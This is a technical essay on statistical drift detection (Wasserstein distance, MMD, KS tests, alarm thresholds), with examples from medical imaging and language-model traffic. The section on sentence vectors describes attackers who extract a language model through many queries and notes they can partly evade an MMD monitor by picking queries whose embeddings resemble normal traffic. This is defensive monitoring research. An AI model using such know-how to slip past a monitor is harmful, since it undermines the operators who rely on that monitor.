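For W1 there is a more precise rule. Suppose f is L-Lipschitz, meaning that it never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of L. Then

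W1(f(P), f(Q)) ≤ L · W1(P,Q)

To prove this, we apply f to both ends of every move in an optimal transport plan from P to Q. This gives a plan from f(P) to f(Q) in which each move is at most L times as long as before. An optimal plan from f(P) to f(Q) can only match or improve on this one.

The inequality gives a lower bound on the shift in the inputs. If L is 10 and the W1 between hidden-layer vectors is 3, the W1 between the inputs is at least 0.3. A small distance between the hidden-layer vectors gives no upper bound on the input shift, because f may map very different inputs to similar vectors.

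Suppose a pipeline subtracts each image's average brightness before passing it to the network, and a new scanner adds 20 grey levels to every pixel. In a million-pixel image, this moves each input by 20 × √1,000,000, so the W1 distance between the old and new raw images is 20,000. After the subtraction, the distance is zero. The network's predictions stay the same, so the operator loses little by missing this shift. But the pipeline might also shrink each image, which can erase the tiny calcium specks that are sometimes the only visible sign of an early cancer. If the new scanner blurs only those specks, a distance between the shrunken images may not reveal the change.

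The rule that a map cannot create a shift holds only if both samples go through the same map. If an engineer updates the encoder in March but keeps reference vectors from January, the distance rises although the inputs have not changed. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, avoid this problem when monitoring a network that adapts and retrains itself while in use. They pass both samples through the network's current version and compute the MMD on the resulting features. Using different maps can also hide a real shift. For example, standardising each sample by its own mean and standard deviation removes any shift in the mean.

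With finite samples, discarding part of the input can make a shift easier to detect because it also removes noise. In the example from the previous section, an MMD test needed 204 inputs per sample to detect a shift of size 1 in 768 dimensions, while a test along the direction of the shift needed 13.

The most drastic reduction keeps only the model's predicted label. Lipton and colleagues showed that under label shift, any change in the class proportions still changes the distribution of predicted labels, provided that the classifier's confusion matrix, which gives the share of each true class that receives each label, is invertible. With two classes, the change in the share of images flagged by the model equals the change in prevalence multiplied by Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). If sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, a rise in prevalence from 2% to 5% raises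 the flagged share from 21.2% to 23.0%. Detecting a change that small reliably takes more than 8,000 images per sample. Under covariate shift there is no such guarantee, because two very different sets of images can receive the same predicted labels.

### Scaling and categorical codes

W1 has the units of the data, so if a software update stores the pixel values of both samples from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, W1 becomes 255 times as large, although the patients and scanner are the same. An alarm with a fixed threshold will go off, but a test that recalculates its threshold will give the same result as before, as will an MMD test that sets its bandwidth with the median heuristic.

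Rescaling one feature relative to the others changes which shifts a test can detect. For example, suppose there are 100 independent features with standard deviation 1, the samples contain 50 inputs each, and the mean of one feature moves by 1. With a large bandwidth, the MMD² rises by 1.8 times its no-shift standard deviation. Multiplying that feature by 3 before the test increases the rise to 11.9 standard deviations, while dividing it by 3 reduces the rise to 0.2.

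Categories have no natural scale. Suppose an operator numbers three scanner makes 0, 1 and 2. If 10% of cases move from make 0 to make 1, W1 is 0.1, but if they move to make 2, it is 0.2, although the numbering is arbitrary. The usual remedy is one-hot coding, which represents each category by a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0s elsewhere. Any two categories are then √2 apart, and W1 is √2 times the total variation distance. Numbering is useful for ordered categories, such as brief, moderate and detailed, because a larger jump should count for more.

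Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, describe a Microsoft system that monitors production language-model traffic by comparing it with the company's evaluation data, using only categories. Privacy rules prevent the engineers from reading users' requests, so a language model inside the protected environment classifies each request along 21 dimensions, such as intent, formality and output length. Only the resulting categories leave that environment.

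Levit and colleagues considered the Wasserstein distance but chose the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, because it responds strongly when a category is missing from one distribution. The Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.10 if a category makes up 2% of production traffic and is absent from the evaluation data, but only 0.017 if the category makes up 52% of production traffic and 50% of the evaluation data. The total variation distance is 0.02 in both cases.

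One way to convert the distance into a score is to divide it by its average after randomly reassigning the evaluation data's frequencies to the categories, then subtract the result from 1. This does not correct for the no-shift baseline, and it fails when production traffic is spread evenly across categories. If four categories each have a 25% share in production and the evaluation shares are 26%, 24%, 25% and 25%, reassigning those shares never changes the distance. The score is then 0, the worst possible value, even though the two distributions are nearly identical.

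### One test per feature or one joint test

Many dimensions raise the Wasserstein baseline and weaken the MMD test. Measuring each feature separately keeps the W1 baseline small and shows the operator which feature has changed, but it cannot detect a change in how the features vary together.

For example, let features A and B each be 1 or −1 with equal probability. Under P they are independent, and under Q they are always equal. Each feature has the same distribution under P and Q, so both per-feature distances are zero. But the joint distributions differ, because P puts a quarter of its probability on each corner of a square, while Q puts half on (1, 1) and half on (−1, −1). Half of the probability has to move a distance of 2, so W1 is 1. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, the MMD² is (1 − e⁻²)²/4, or 0.187.

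A software error can cause a shift like this. If a faulty database query assigns patients' ages to the wrong images, the ages and the images each keep their old distribution, but the relation between them is gone.

When the distributions of individual features change, the number of features that change determines which approach needs fewer inputs. The table gives the number of inputs per sample needed for 80% power with 768 independent Gaussian features. The per-feature test compares the two means of each feature and applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the false alarm rate by the number of features.

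| Shift | One test per feature | Joint MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| One feature moves by 1 | 47 | 204 |
| Every feature moves by 0.1 | 255 | 27 |

When only one of 768 features has shifted, the joint test adds the noise of the 767 unchanged features to that feature's signal. But the MMD also adds up small changes across many features, which helps when no single feature has moved far enough to stand out.

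Most practical per-feature monitors use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test instead of comparing means. Its statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves, whereas W1 is the area between them. The KS statistic depends only on the order of the values, so rescaling a feature does not change it. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) reports that, in simulations, KS tests with a Bonferroni correction were well suited to detecting a change in every feature's mean. A joint test is therefore not always necessary, even for a widespread shift.

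Averaging results across features can hide a change that is clear in a single feature. Yang (2026), in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service*, simulated 20 features, shifted five of them by 0.5, and computed the population stability index, which sums (qᵢ − pᵢ) log(qᵢ/pᵢ) over the bins of a feature's histogram. For a Gaussian feature, the index is roughly the square of the shift in standard deviations, so it is about 0.25 for each shifted feature. The average over all 20 was 0.068, which is negligible on Yang's scale, whereas 0.251 is significant. The KS tests detected the change in all five features even at a shift of 0.2.

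Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, tested shift detection on 20 artificial data streams from five families. The streams keep P(X) fixed and change how the class depends on the inputs, which is concept shift. The researchers included the class in the tested data because the inputs alone contain no change to detect. MMD, the sliced Wasserstein distance and KS tests on random projections detected the change in all five families. In two families, KS tests on the separate columns detected none of the changes, because neither the class frequencies nor the distribution of the inputs had changed.

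The same researchers, most of whom work at the online retailer Trendyol, then used 137.5 million rows of the company's data. They represented each row by 11 numbers, added an artificial label, and changed the label's relation to the inputs partway through. When the change altered between 5% and 10% of the labels, its size had a correlation of 0.94 with an MMD using 200 random Fourier features and 0.82 with the sliced Wasserstein distance. When fewer than 0.6% of labels changed, neither distance was reliable. Because the labels and the shift were synthetic, and the label became more frequent overall, the experiment does not show how well either distance detects covariate shift.

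The per-column KS test raised an alarm in every batch of this data, including those before the change. Pullu and colleagues traced this to columns that resemble identifiers, which they had deliberately kept in the benchmark. An operator should remove these columns before measuring shift, because their values differ between the reference sample and the batches for reasons unrelated to the drift.

Like all per-feature methods, the Microsoft system does not detect changes in the correlation between dimensions. Its overall score is a weighted average over the 21 dimensions, with less weight on those that largely repeat others, which only prevents double counting. Levit and colleagues found that generating evaluation data by choosing each dimension independently gave implausible requests, such as a legal document in a casual tone, so they built a generator that preserves dependence between pairs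 of dimensions. The implausible data would score just as well on their drift measure, because its frequencies along each dimension are correct.

### The *Failing Loudly* experiments

Rabanser and colleagues' comparison of representations became the standard reference for this choice. They artificially shifted two collections of small images, the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The shifts included added noise, rotations, missing classes and adversarial images, which have pixels changed slightly to make a classifier fail. Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images.

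They represented the images in several ways:

- The raw pixels gave 784 numbers for a digit and 3,072 for a photograph.
- Principal components analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, reduced each image to 32 numbers.
- Random projections and two autoencoders also gave 32 numbers each. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and learns to reconstruct it, but one of the two had only random, untrained weights.
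- A classifier's output probabilities gave 10 numbers, one for each class.

For each representation they ran one KS test per dimension with a Bonferroni correction, and one joint MMD test with the median heuristic. The shifted samples had between 10 and 10,000 images, but the MMD tests stopped at 1,000 because of their computing cost. The table gives the share of shifts that each test detected, averaged over both datasets and all types of shift:

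| Representation | KS, 100 images | KS, 1,000 images | KS, 10,000 images | MMD, 100 images | MMD, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% | 28% | 55% |
| PCA | 36% | 54% | 63% | 38% | 55% |
| Random projection | 27% | 55% | 68% | 31% | 54% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 33% | 56% | 77% | 43% | 61% |
| Trained autoencoder | 38% | 55% | 69% | 38% | 59% |
| Classifier probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% | 35% | 50% |

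KS tests on the classifier's probabilities did best overall, and they need no encoder beyond the classifier that operators already have. But with 1,000 images, the MMD did worse on these probabilities than on any other representation.

Scaling probably explains the difference. A confident classifier gives one class a probability near 1 and the others probabilities near 0, so most pairs of outputs are about √2 apart, and the median heuristic sets the bandwidth on that scale. If an unlikely class's typical probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the outputs move by only about 0.01, which hardly affects the MMD or W1. The KS test uses only the order of the values, so its statistic can still reach its maximum of 1. Taking logarithms of the probabilities first would make both distances sensitive to the change.

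Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that any dimensionality reduction can hide a shift, but speculated that this would be very rare unless someone caused it deliberately. Their results suggest it is more common. With 10,000 images, KS tests detected 72% of the shifts on raw pixels but only 63% after PCA, even though the Bonferroni correction is much stricter for thousands of pixels than for 32 components.

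When Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the study in 2026, their detection rates differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They reproduced the tests on raw pixels and random projections, but not the test on classifier probabilities, so the evidence for the best-known result still comes from the original experiments.

Their results for adversarial images support it indirectly. With 1,000 images, KS tests on the raw pixels of CIFAR-10 detected none of these shifts, and the MMD detected 7%. In the original study, KS tests on classifier probabilities detected 83% across the two datasets. An adversarial change alters the pixels very little but changes the classifier's output a lot, which is possible because the classifier's Lipschitz constant L is very large.

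A representation can also be a single number. *Kernel Landmarks* replaces each input with its kernel similarity to one chosen data point, then computes a Wasserstein distance between the two samples' similarity values. In simulations with MNIST digits, this detected class imbalance better than the MMD did.

### Sentence vectors and language-model traffic

For text, the usual representation is a sentence vector, computed by an encoder network that places sentences with similar meanings close together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applies the MMD to these vectors to detect attackers who send a language model many queries in order to train a copy of it. Each query may look harmless, but together they shift the distribution of the traffic.

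The test averaged four Gaussian kernels, with bandwidths from half to four times the value given by the median heuristic. With windows of 1,500 queries, it detected every window made up entirely of attack queries, 94% of those with 10% attack queries and 59% of those with 5%. It raised a false alarm in 0.3% of normal windows.

A small share of attack traffic is hard to detect because MMD² scales with the square of that share. If a fraction ρ of the traffic comes from an attacker, the average kernel features move only ρ of the way towards the attacker's, so MMD² is ρ² times its value for pure attack traffic. At a 5% share, it is 1/400 of that value. The spread of MMD² estimates when there is no shift shrinks like 1/n, so detecting half the share takes four times as many queries. On a subset of the data, the detection rate at a 5% share rose from 1% with 100 queries to 74% with 1,500. W1 is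 proportional to ρ, but in several hundred dimensions, the W1 between finite samples is so large even without a shift that it would obscure a change this small.

Detection also depended on the encoder. Liu and colleagues compared five encoders, which produce vectors with 384 or 768 dimensions. Detection ranged from 52% to 72% at a 5% share and from 91% to 100% at a 10% share. The best encoder at 5% was not the best at 10%.

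An attacker who knows the representation can partly evade detection by choosing queries whose vectors stay close to normal traffic. In one such attack by Liu and colleagues, detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70%, but the copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%.

The windows in these experiments came from public datasets. In some of them, the attack queries were derived from Wikipedia and the normal ones were film reviews or other test material. The MMD may therefore have partly detected the difference between two collections of text. Real traffic is also likely to be more varied.

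### Approximate MMD and PCA on high-dimensional vectors

Yang compared the exact MMD with an approximation from 500 random Fourier features, using synthetic vectors with 768 dimensions and 500 vectors in each sample:

| Scenario | Approximate MMD | Exact MMD |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.039 | 0.000 |
| Mild shift | 0.068 | 0.056 |
| Severe shift | 0.264 | 0.266 |

The exact and approximate calculations agreed on whether there was a shift. Yang attributes the approximation's higher no-shift value to the random features, but self-pairs, in which a vector is compared with itself, explain it better. The approximation apparently included them, while the exact calculation left them out. If the bandwidth equals the median distance, the average similarity of two different vectors is about e^(−1/2), or 0.61. Self-pairs then give the plug-in estimate of MMD² a no-shift baseline of (1 − 0.61) × (1/500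 + 1/500), or 0.0016, whose square root is 0.040. Adding this baseline to the square of the exact value for the mild shift gives an MMD of 0.069, almost the same as the approximate value. More random features would not remove this bias.

Yang's results also show that the bandwidth matters a lot in this many dimensions. Reducing it to a quarter of the median heuristic's value lowered the approximate test's power from 100% to 6.5% for the mild shift and to 51.5% for the severe one.

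PCA is another way to make long vectors manageable, but the directions with the most variance may not be the ones that shift. Suppose 10 directions have variance 1 and another 90 have variance 0.01. The first 10 principal components then hold 92% of the total variance. If PCA keeps only those 10 and the mean moves by 0.4 along one of the other 90 directions, the distribution of the kept components stays the same, even though the shift is four standard deviations and a test of that direction would need only a handful of inputs to detect it.

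For real sentence vectors, the number of components to keep is not obvious either. In *How fine a change can moments see?*, Kaleche (2026) cut streams of these vectors into windows of 200 and used PCA to reduce each window to its intrinsic dimension before analysing its shape. In one experiment, this meant going from 1,024 dimensions to 9. PCA fits a flat subspace, so if the data lie on a curved surface, keeping so few components can discard much of their variation.

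Kaleche then altered real sentence vectors in controlled ways and found that the best MMD bandwidth was close to the spatial scale of the change, with a median ratio of 1.12 over 26 measurements. The median heuristic can therefore give too large a bandwidth for a change within one topic, as it did for the BLOB clusters. Kaleche also constructed changes designed to evade tests based on the mean, the covariance, the kurtosis and the distances to nearest neighbours. Only an MMD with a matched bandwidth detected them. Since an operator rarely knows the scale of a change in advance, this is another reason to combine several bandwidths.

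## Setting an alarm threshold, and how many samples it takes

After choosing a representation and a distance, an operator still needs a rule for when a reading is high enough to raise an alarm. The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, but both the baseline reading without shift and the scatter of readings depend on the sample sizes.

When two samples of 100 values each come from the same standard normal distribution, the W1 distance between them averages about 0.18 and exceeds an alarm threshold of 0.1 about nine times in ten. With 1,000 values in each sample, the false alarm rate is about 3%, and with 10,000 it is practically zero. But with 10,000 values, the same threshold would almost never detect a shift of 0.05 in the mean, even though that shift is 3.5 times the standard error of the difference in sample means.

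### Default thresholds in monitoring tools

According to Evidently AI's *Customize Data Drift*, the open-source monitoring library Evidently uses this cut-off for datasets of more than 1,000 objects. It reports drift in a numerical feature when the normalised W1, measured in standard deviations, is 0.1 or more. For smaller datasets, it uses a KS test on each numerical feature. The company avoids statistical tests on large datasets because even tiny differences can look statistically significant.

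Evidently AI decides whether to use the fixed cut-off of 0.1 based on the size of the reference sample alone. It therefore uses the cut-off for a reference sample of 1,200 even when the window has only 100 samples. If a feature is normal and nothing has changed, W1 then averages 0.13 and exceeds the cut-off about three times in four. The library reports drift in the whole dataset when half of the features have drifted. With 14 independent, unchanged features of this kind, at least seven would exceed the cut-off in about 99% of windows. A real shift in three features would not count as dataset drift on its own.

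According to NannyML's *Thresholds*, the library cuts the reference data into chunks, computes the distance for each, and sets the threshold three standard deviations above the average. For W1, it uses only this upper limit. The rule allows for the baseline as long as new windows are as large as the chunks. Three standard deviations would mean a false alarm rate of about 0.1% if the distances were normally distributed, but W1 has a longer upper tail, and for a normal feature the rate is closer to 1%.

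DataEval, a library for evaluating datasets, divides each feature's W1 by the W1 between the training and validation data, and reports drift if the ratio exceeds 1.4 for any feature. This corrects for the baseline only when the window is as large as the validation set. One example in its documentation has 200 training vectors, 100 validation vectors, a window of 50 and 64 features. Because the window is smaller than the validation set, a typical ratio would be about 1.3 even without a shift, and the ratio for at least one of the 64 features would almost certainly exceed 1.4.

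For the MMD, p-values are more common. Alibi Detect's *alibi_detect.cd.mmd module* and DataEval both default to a permutation test with 100 permutations and a level of 0.05. Older versions of Evidently used a fixed MMD cut-off of 0.015 for more than 1,000 vectors, according to Evidently AI's *Embeddings drift parameters*. For smaller datasets, these versions split the reference sample at random 100 times and used the 95th percentile of the MMD between the two parts as the cut-off. This cut-off can be wrong when the samples compared in use differ in size from those two parts. If the software splits 1,000 reference vectors into halves of 500 but the window has only 100, chance variation in the MMD² is nearly three times as large in use as in the calibration.

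### The permutation test

A permutation test finds the threshold for the actual sample sizes, by measuring how large the distance gets when the division into two samples is arbitrary:

1. Compute the distance between the m reference inputs and the n inputs in the window.
2. Pool all m + n inputs.
3. Assign m of them at random to a new reference sample and the rest to a new window, and compute the distance again.
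4. Repeat the third step B times.
5. Count the reshuffled distances that are at least as large as the original one, add 1, and divide by B + 1. This is the p-value.
6. Raise an alarm if the p-value is at most α, the false alarm rate chosen in advance.

If P = Q and the inputs are independent, every division of the pool is equally likely. The original distance is then one of B + 1 interchangeable values, and the chance that it ranks among the top 5% is at most 5%. This bound holds for any sample size, any number of dimensions and any distance. The Wasserstein baseline does not increase the false alarm rate, because it raises the reshuffled distances too. The bound covers only false alarms, so a valid test may still miss most real shifts.

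In the six-point example, the reference sample {0, 1, 2} and the window {1, 2, 6} have a W1 of 2. The point at 6 makes this distance large whichever sample it belongs to. Of the 20 ways to divide the six points into two groups of three, 18 give a W1 of 2 and the other two give 2.67. The observed distance is the smallest possible, so the p-value is 1. With samples this small, the p-value cannot fall below 2/20, so a test at the 5% level could never raise an alarm.

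The main drawback of a permutation test is computing time. Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022), in *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test*, note that users usually run 100 to 1,000 permutations, each of which takes time quadratic in the sample size for the MMD. An efficient program computes the kernel values once and changes only which ones it adds up for each permutation. W1 in several dimensions has no such shortcut, because each permutation creates a new transport problem.

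### Dependent data, seasons and too few permutations

Related inputs, such as the four images of one mammography case, have to be reshuffled together. If the brightness values of those four images have a correlation of 0.5, their average has 2.5 times the variance it would have if the images were independent. A test designed for a 5% false alarm rate then raises false alarms more than 20% of the time if it reshuffles images individually. If consecutive days resemble each other, the operator can reshuffle whole weeks, but this needs a long history. With one week in the window and five in the reference sample, there are only six arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 1/6.

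Seasonal traffic can set off alarms for differences the operator already knows about. If a clinic sees symptomatic patients on Mondays, a Monday window differs from a reference sample collected over whole weeks, and the test correctly rejects P = Q. Reshuffling Monday inputs only with other Monday inputs removes this known difference.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applies a KS test to the scores of classifiers that rate prompts for harmfulness. With a threshold set on one collection of harmless prompts, the false alarm rate for one classifier was 4.3%. It rose to 23.4% when the harmless traffic also included other sources, such as code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations. Recalibrating the threshold on a representative mixture lowered it to 2.6%. A hospital's reference sample should likewise contain all the variety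 that the operator considers normal.

The number of permutations limits how strict a test can be. With B = 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099, so an operator who wants a level of 0.001 needs at least 999 permutations. Some programs don't add 1 to the numerator and denominator, which allows a p-value of zero. The alarm then goes off whenever the original distance exceeds all 100 others, which happens about 1% of the time when there is no shift, even if the operator has set a stricter level. Using few permutations also makes the result less repeatable. If the exact p-value is 0.05, the estimate from 100 permutations has a standard deviation of 0.022, so running the test again on the same data may reverse the result.

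### Thresholds without permutations

Shekhar and colleagues change the MMD statistic so that it has a standard normal distribution in large samples when there is no shift. Their test splits both samples in half. It estimates the witness function from one half, then uses the other half to test whether that function's average differs between the two samples, much like a t-test. At the 5% level, the threshold is always 1.645. The test runs hundreds of times faster, but they estimate that it loses a factor of about √2 in power, so it needs about 40% more inputs to detect small shifts in many dimensions.

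One older shortcut, fitting a gamma distribution to the no-shift values, is fast but has no guarantee. Another uses the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. It is sound in large samples if the kernel is fixed, but nobody has shown that it remains so when the bandwidth depends on the data.

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* proposes a test that also works for W1. It divides the training data, the reference sample and the window into equal numbers of batches. For each training batch, it computes the distance to one reference batch and to one window batch. A paired t-test then checks whether the two distances differ on average. The baseline is the same in both distances, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Because the t-test is two-sided, it can also detect a window that lies unusually close to the training data.

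For W1, a t-test on batches takes much less computing time than a permutation test on the full samples, because the time to compute W1 grows with the cube of the sample size. With 5,000 inputs in 50 batches of 100, the upper bound on the running time is 2.5 million times lower than for 1,000 permutations of the full samples. But the W1 distance between small batches is high even without a shift, which makes small shifts harder to detect, and the t-test requires the batches to be independent.

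### Tolerated shifts

With enough data, any of these tests will detect a shift that nobody cares about. For a change in the mean of one feature by δ standard deviations, a two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power when each sample contains

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/δ²

inputs. The numbers grow quickly:

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Inputs per sample |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
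| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |

A service with millions of requests a day can easily collect 157,000 samples, and it would then get alarms for shifts of a hundredth of a standard deviation.

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) argue in *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* that no test can reliably detect shifts whose Wasserstein distance shrinks faster than 1/√n. This matches the formula for a shift in the mean, but it is not true of every shift. For example, if a software update starts rounding brightness to three decimals, each value moves a negligible distance, but checking for a fourth decimal reveals the change immediately.

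With large samples, it is better to test whether the distance exceeds a tolerated size Δ, so the hypothesis to reject is D(P,Q) ≤ Δ instead of P = Q. For the mean of one feature, the alarm goes off when the observed difference exceeds Δ by more than 1.645 standard errors. With 157,000 inputs per sample and a tolerance of 0.05, that threshold is 0.056, so a true shift of 0.01 almost never sets it off. But the same tolerance raises the sample size needed to detect a shift of 0.1 with 80% power from 1,570 inputs per sample to about 4,950.

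A permutation test cannot test whether a shift exceeds a tolerance Δ, because reshuffling simulates P = Q rather than two distributions that are Δ apart. For the MMD, the operator can use a confidence interval, since the estimate is approximately normal when there is a clear shift. In the earlier test case, with 10 dimensions, 500 inputs per sample and a mean shift of 0.4, MMD² is 0.0049 and its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.0017. A typical 95% interval runs from 0.0016 to 0.0082, which corresponds to mean shifts between about 0.23 and 0.52. If the operator tolerates a mean shift of 0.2, for which MMD² is 0.0012, the whole interval lies above the tolerance and an alarm is justified.

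For W2 in several dimensions, the baseline makes an interval around the plug-in estimate useless. The lower bound described earlier, W2(window, A) − W2(B, A), is safer, where A and B are two batches from P. If the lower confidence limit for this difference is above the tolerance, then the true distance is also above it, at the stated confidence level.

### Testing every day

A test's 5% false alarm rate applies to a single use. If an operator runs the test daily for 30 days and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Monitoring several features also increases the chance of a false alarm. An example in Microsoft's *Monitor the performance of models deployed to production* runs every night, compares the ten most important features, and sends an e-mail if any feature exceeds its threshold. If each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a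 false alarm, false alarms would trigger an e-mail on 40% of days.

Daily results are not independent, because every window is compared with the same reference sample. Suppose a two-sided test at the 5% level compares the means of a reference sample and windows of the same size. If the reference mean equals the true mean, the daily false alarm rate is only 0.6%. If it is off by two standard errors, the rate is 22% and stays there until someone replaces the reference sample. The 5% rate is an average over all possible reference samples, so an operator who has only one may see a very different rate.

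With the Bonferroni correction, the level for each of 30 tests is 0.0017, and detecting the same shift with 80% power takes about twice as many inputs. The Šidák correction assumes independent tests and gives almost the same level, 1 − 0.95^(1/30). Both require fixing the number of tests in advance. For a monitor with no planned end, the levels can shrink over time so that their sum stays below 5%. One such sequence sets the level at 0.03/t² on day t, but this falls to 0.00003 by day 30.

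Most operators can tolerate an occasional false alarm, so it is more practical to choose how often they occur. A daily test at the 5% level gives one every 20 days on average, and a test at the 0.27% level gives one a year. Seldon's Alibi Detect includes an online MMD detector that works this way. The user enters how long the detector should run, on average, before a false alarm, and the software finds matching thresholds by simulation.

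Sequential tests limit the probability of a false alarm over the monitor's entire run. One kind works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λ(T − μ) for each new score T, where μ is the average score without a shift and λ is a stake chosen before T arrives. The alarm goes off if the wealth reaches 20. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. After a shift, a well-chosen stake makes the wealth grow.

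The guarantee assumes that μ is known, but in practice it is estimated from a finite reference sample. In Leong's simulations over 500 steps, the false alarm rate was at most 0.8% with the true μ and between 1.0% and 4.5% with an estimate from 500 scores. These rates are still below 5%, but the increase from estimating μ would matter more over a longer period.

### False alarms in the *Cry Wolf* study

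In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured false alarms over simulated months of daily monitoring, using the Adult Income set of about 30,000 census records with 14 features. Singh drew a new batch each day without any shift and counted the days with an alarm. In a separate experiment, Singh gradually increased everyone's age by 5 to 20 years over ten days and counted how often each detector detected the shift.

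The study included the KS test, the MMD, the population stability index (PSI), the least-squares density difference (LSDD), which is a kernel estimate of the gap between two densities, and a classifier trained to tell the batch from the reference sample. The first four columns of numbers give the number of days out of 30 with a false alarm, averaged over five random seeds. The last two give the share of drift days with an alarm.

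| Detector | 50 inputs a day | 100 | 200 | 500 | Age rises by 5 | Age rises by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 46% |

The fixed PSI cut-off of 0.2 used here produces false alarms when batches are small. With ten bins and a large reference sample, PSI averages about 9/n when there is no shift, where n is the batch size. That average is 0.18 for a batch of 50, so some of the 14 features will exceed 0.2 almost every day even without a shift. It falls to 0.018 for a batch of 500.

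The MMD's failure to detect a 20-year change in age is harder to accept at face value. Such a change is about one and a half standard deviations, which an MMD test on standardised features should detect easily. Singh blames the default kernel settings but does not report scaling the features. One of the 14 features is a census weight with values in the hundreds of thousands. Without scaling, this weight would determine nearly all of the distance between two records, and age would hardly affect it.

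The study's results on the Bonferroni correction are not usable. Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the tabulated counts with and without it are identical for every detector and batch size. The corrected level of 0.007 is also wrong, because 0.05/14 is 0.0036. The uncorrected counts are suspiciously low. Over all ten batch sizes and five seeds, the MMD test ran on 1,500 days without a shift. A permutation test at the 5% level should have raised about 75 alarms, but the table implies nine. Perhaps the stricter level was applied in both rows. With one dataset and five seeds, the study is good evidence about PSI and small batches, but weak evidence about the other detectors.

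### Thresholds calibrated on whole streams

A monitor with a sliding window tests overlapping data at every step, so neither Bonferroni nor a single permutation test fits it well. In the June 2026 study of safety classifiers, Leong instead simulated 50 streams without a shift, recorded the highest KS statistic in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these maxima. This accounts for the overlap and the length of the stream. The false alarm rates still ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across the four classifiers. Leong did not test why they varied, but the 97th percentile of 50 values lies close to the largest, so the threshold is bound to be noisy.

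In 800 runs with five kinds of shift, every shifted stream eventually set off an alarm. Leong counted 86.8% of the runs as valid detections, because in the rest the alarm came before the shift or a matching unshifted stream also set one off. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless, so the shifts were much larger than a typical change of input. The shifts also changed the class frequencies, so the experiment did not test covariate shift alone.

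The study also compares detectors, and its most useful result is the effect of reference sample size. When shifted prompts gradually rose to 30% of the traffic, the KS test detected the shift in 4 of 10 streams with 100 reference scores and in all 10 with 500. An earlier version of the study reported that the betting test was better on weak shifts, but Leong withdrew this claim after giving both tests the same 500 scores. In that comparison the KS test was faster, with an average delay of 72 steps against 123 for the betting test.

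The MMD on the classifiers' internal representations detected all 120 shifted streams in the first full window of 100 prompts. Leong computed the MMD only on windows that lay entirely after the shift, so this result does not show that it is slower than the KS test, which needed between 23 and 93 steps on average. On 30 unshifted windows per classifier, the MMD raised no false alarms for one classifier, one each for two others, and three for Llama Guard. Leong attributes those three to Llama Guard's more widely spread representations, but chance is enough to explain them, since a test with a true false alarm rate of 5% raises three or more in 30 windows almost one time in five.

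### Choosing the window size

The smallest shift that matters determines the window size. For the mean of one feature, a shift of δ standard deviations and a reference sample of m inputs, the required n follows from

1/n + 1/m = δ²/(z + 0.84)²

where z is 1.96 for a single two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. Suppose that a screening clinic has 1,200 reference cases and receives 250 cases a week. To detect a change in brightness of 0.2 standard deviations, it needs a window of 235 cases, or about one week. For a change of 0.1 it needs about 2,270 cases, or nine weeks. For 0.05 no window is long enough unless the clinic enlarges its reference sample to more than 3,140 cases.

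If the clinic tests every week and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm per year, the significance level for each test is 0.05/52 and z rises to 3.30. The window needed to detect a change of 0.2 then grows from 235 cases to about 670, or almost three weeks of data.

No such formula covers W1 or the MMD on real representations, but the operator can find the answer by simulation:

1. Describe the smallest shift that deserves an alarm as an operation on real inputs, for example brightening every image by a certain amount or replacing 5% of the cases with cases from another scanner.
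2. Decide how many false alarms per year are acceptable, and divide by the number of tests to get the level of each test.
3. Draw n past cases that are not in the reference sample, apply the shift to them, and run the complete test, including the permutations.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and record the share of alarms. With 400 repetitions, a power of 80% has a standard error of 2 percentage points.
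5. Increase n until the power is high enough.
6. Run the test on real past windows of that size without the artificial shift. They should come from different days and seasons, so that the false alarm rate reflects normal variation.

The last step, checking the false alarm rate, needs the most data. At a level of 0.001, we would expect only one false alarm even in 1,000 past windows, so most operators can check their rate only roughly.

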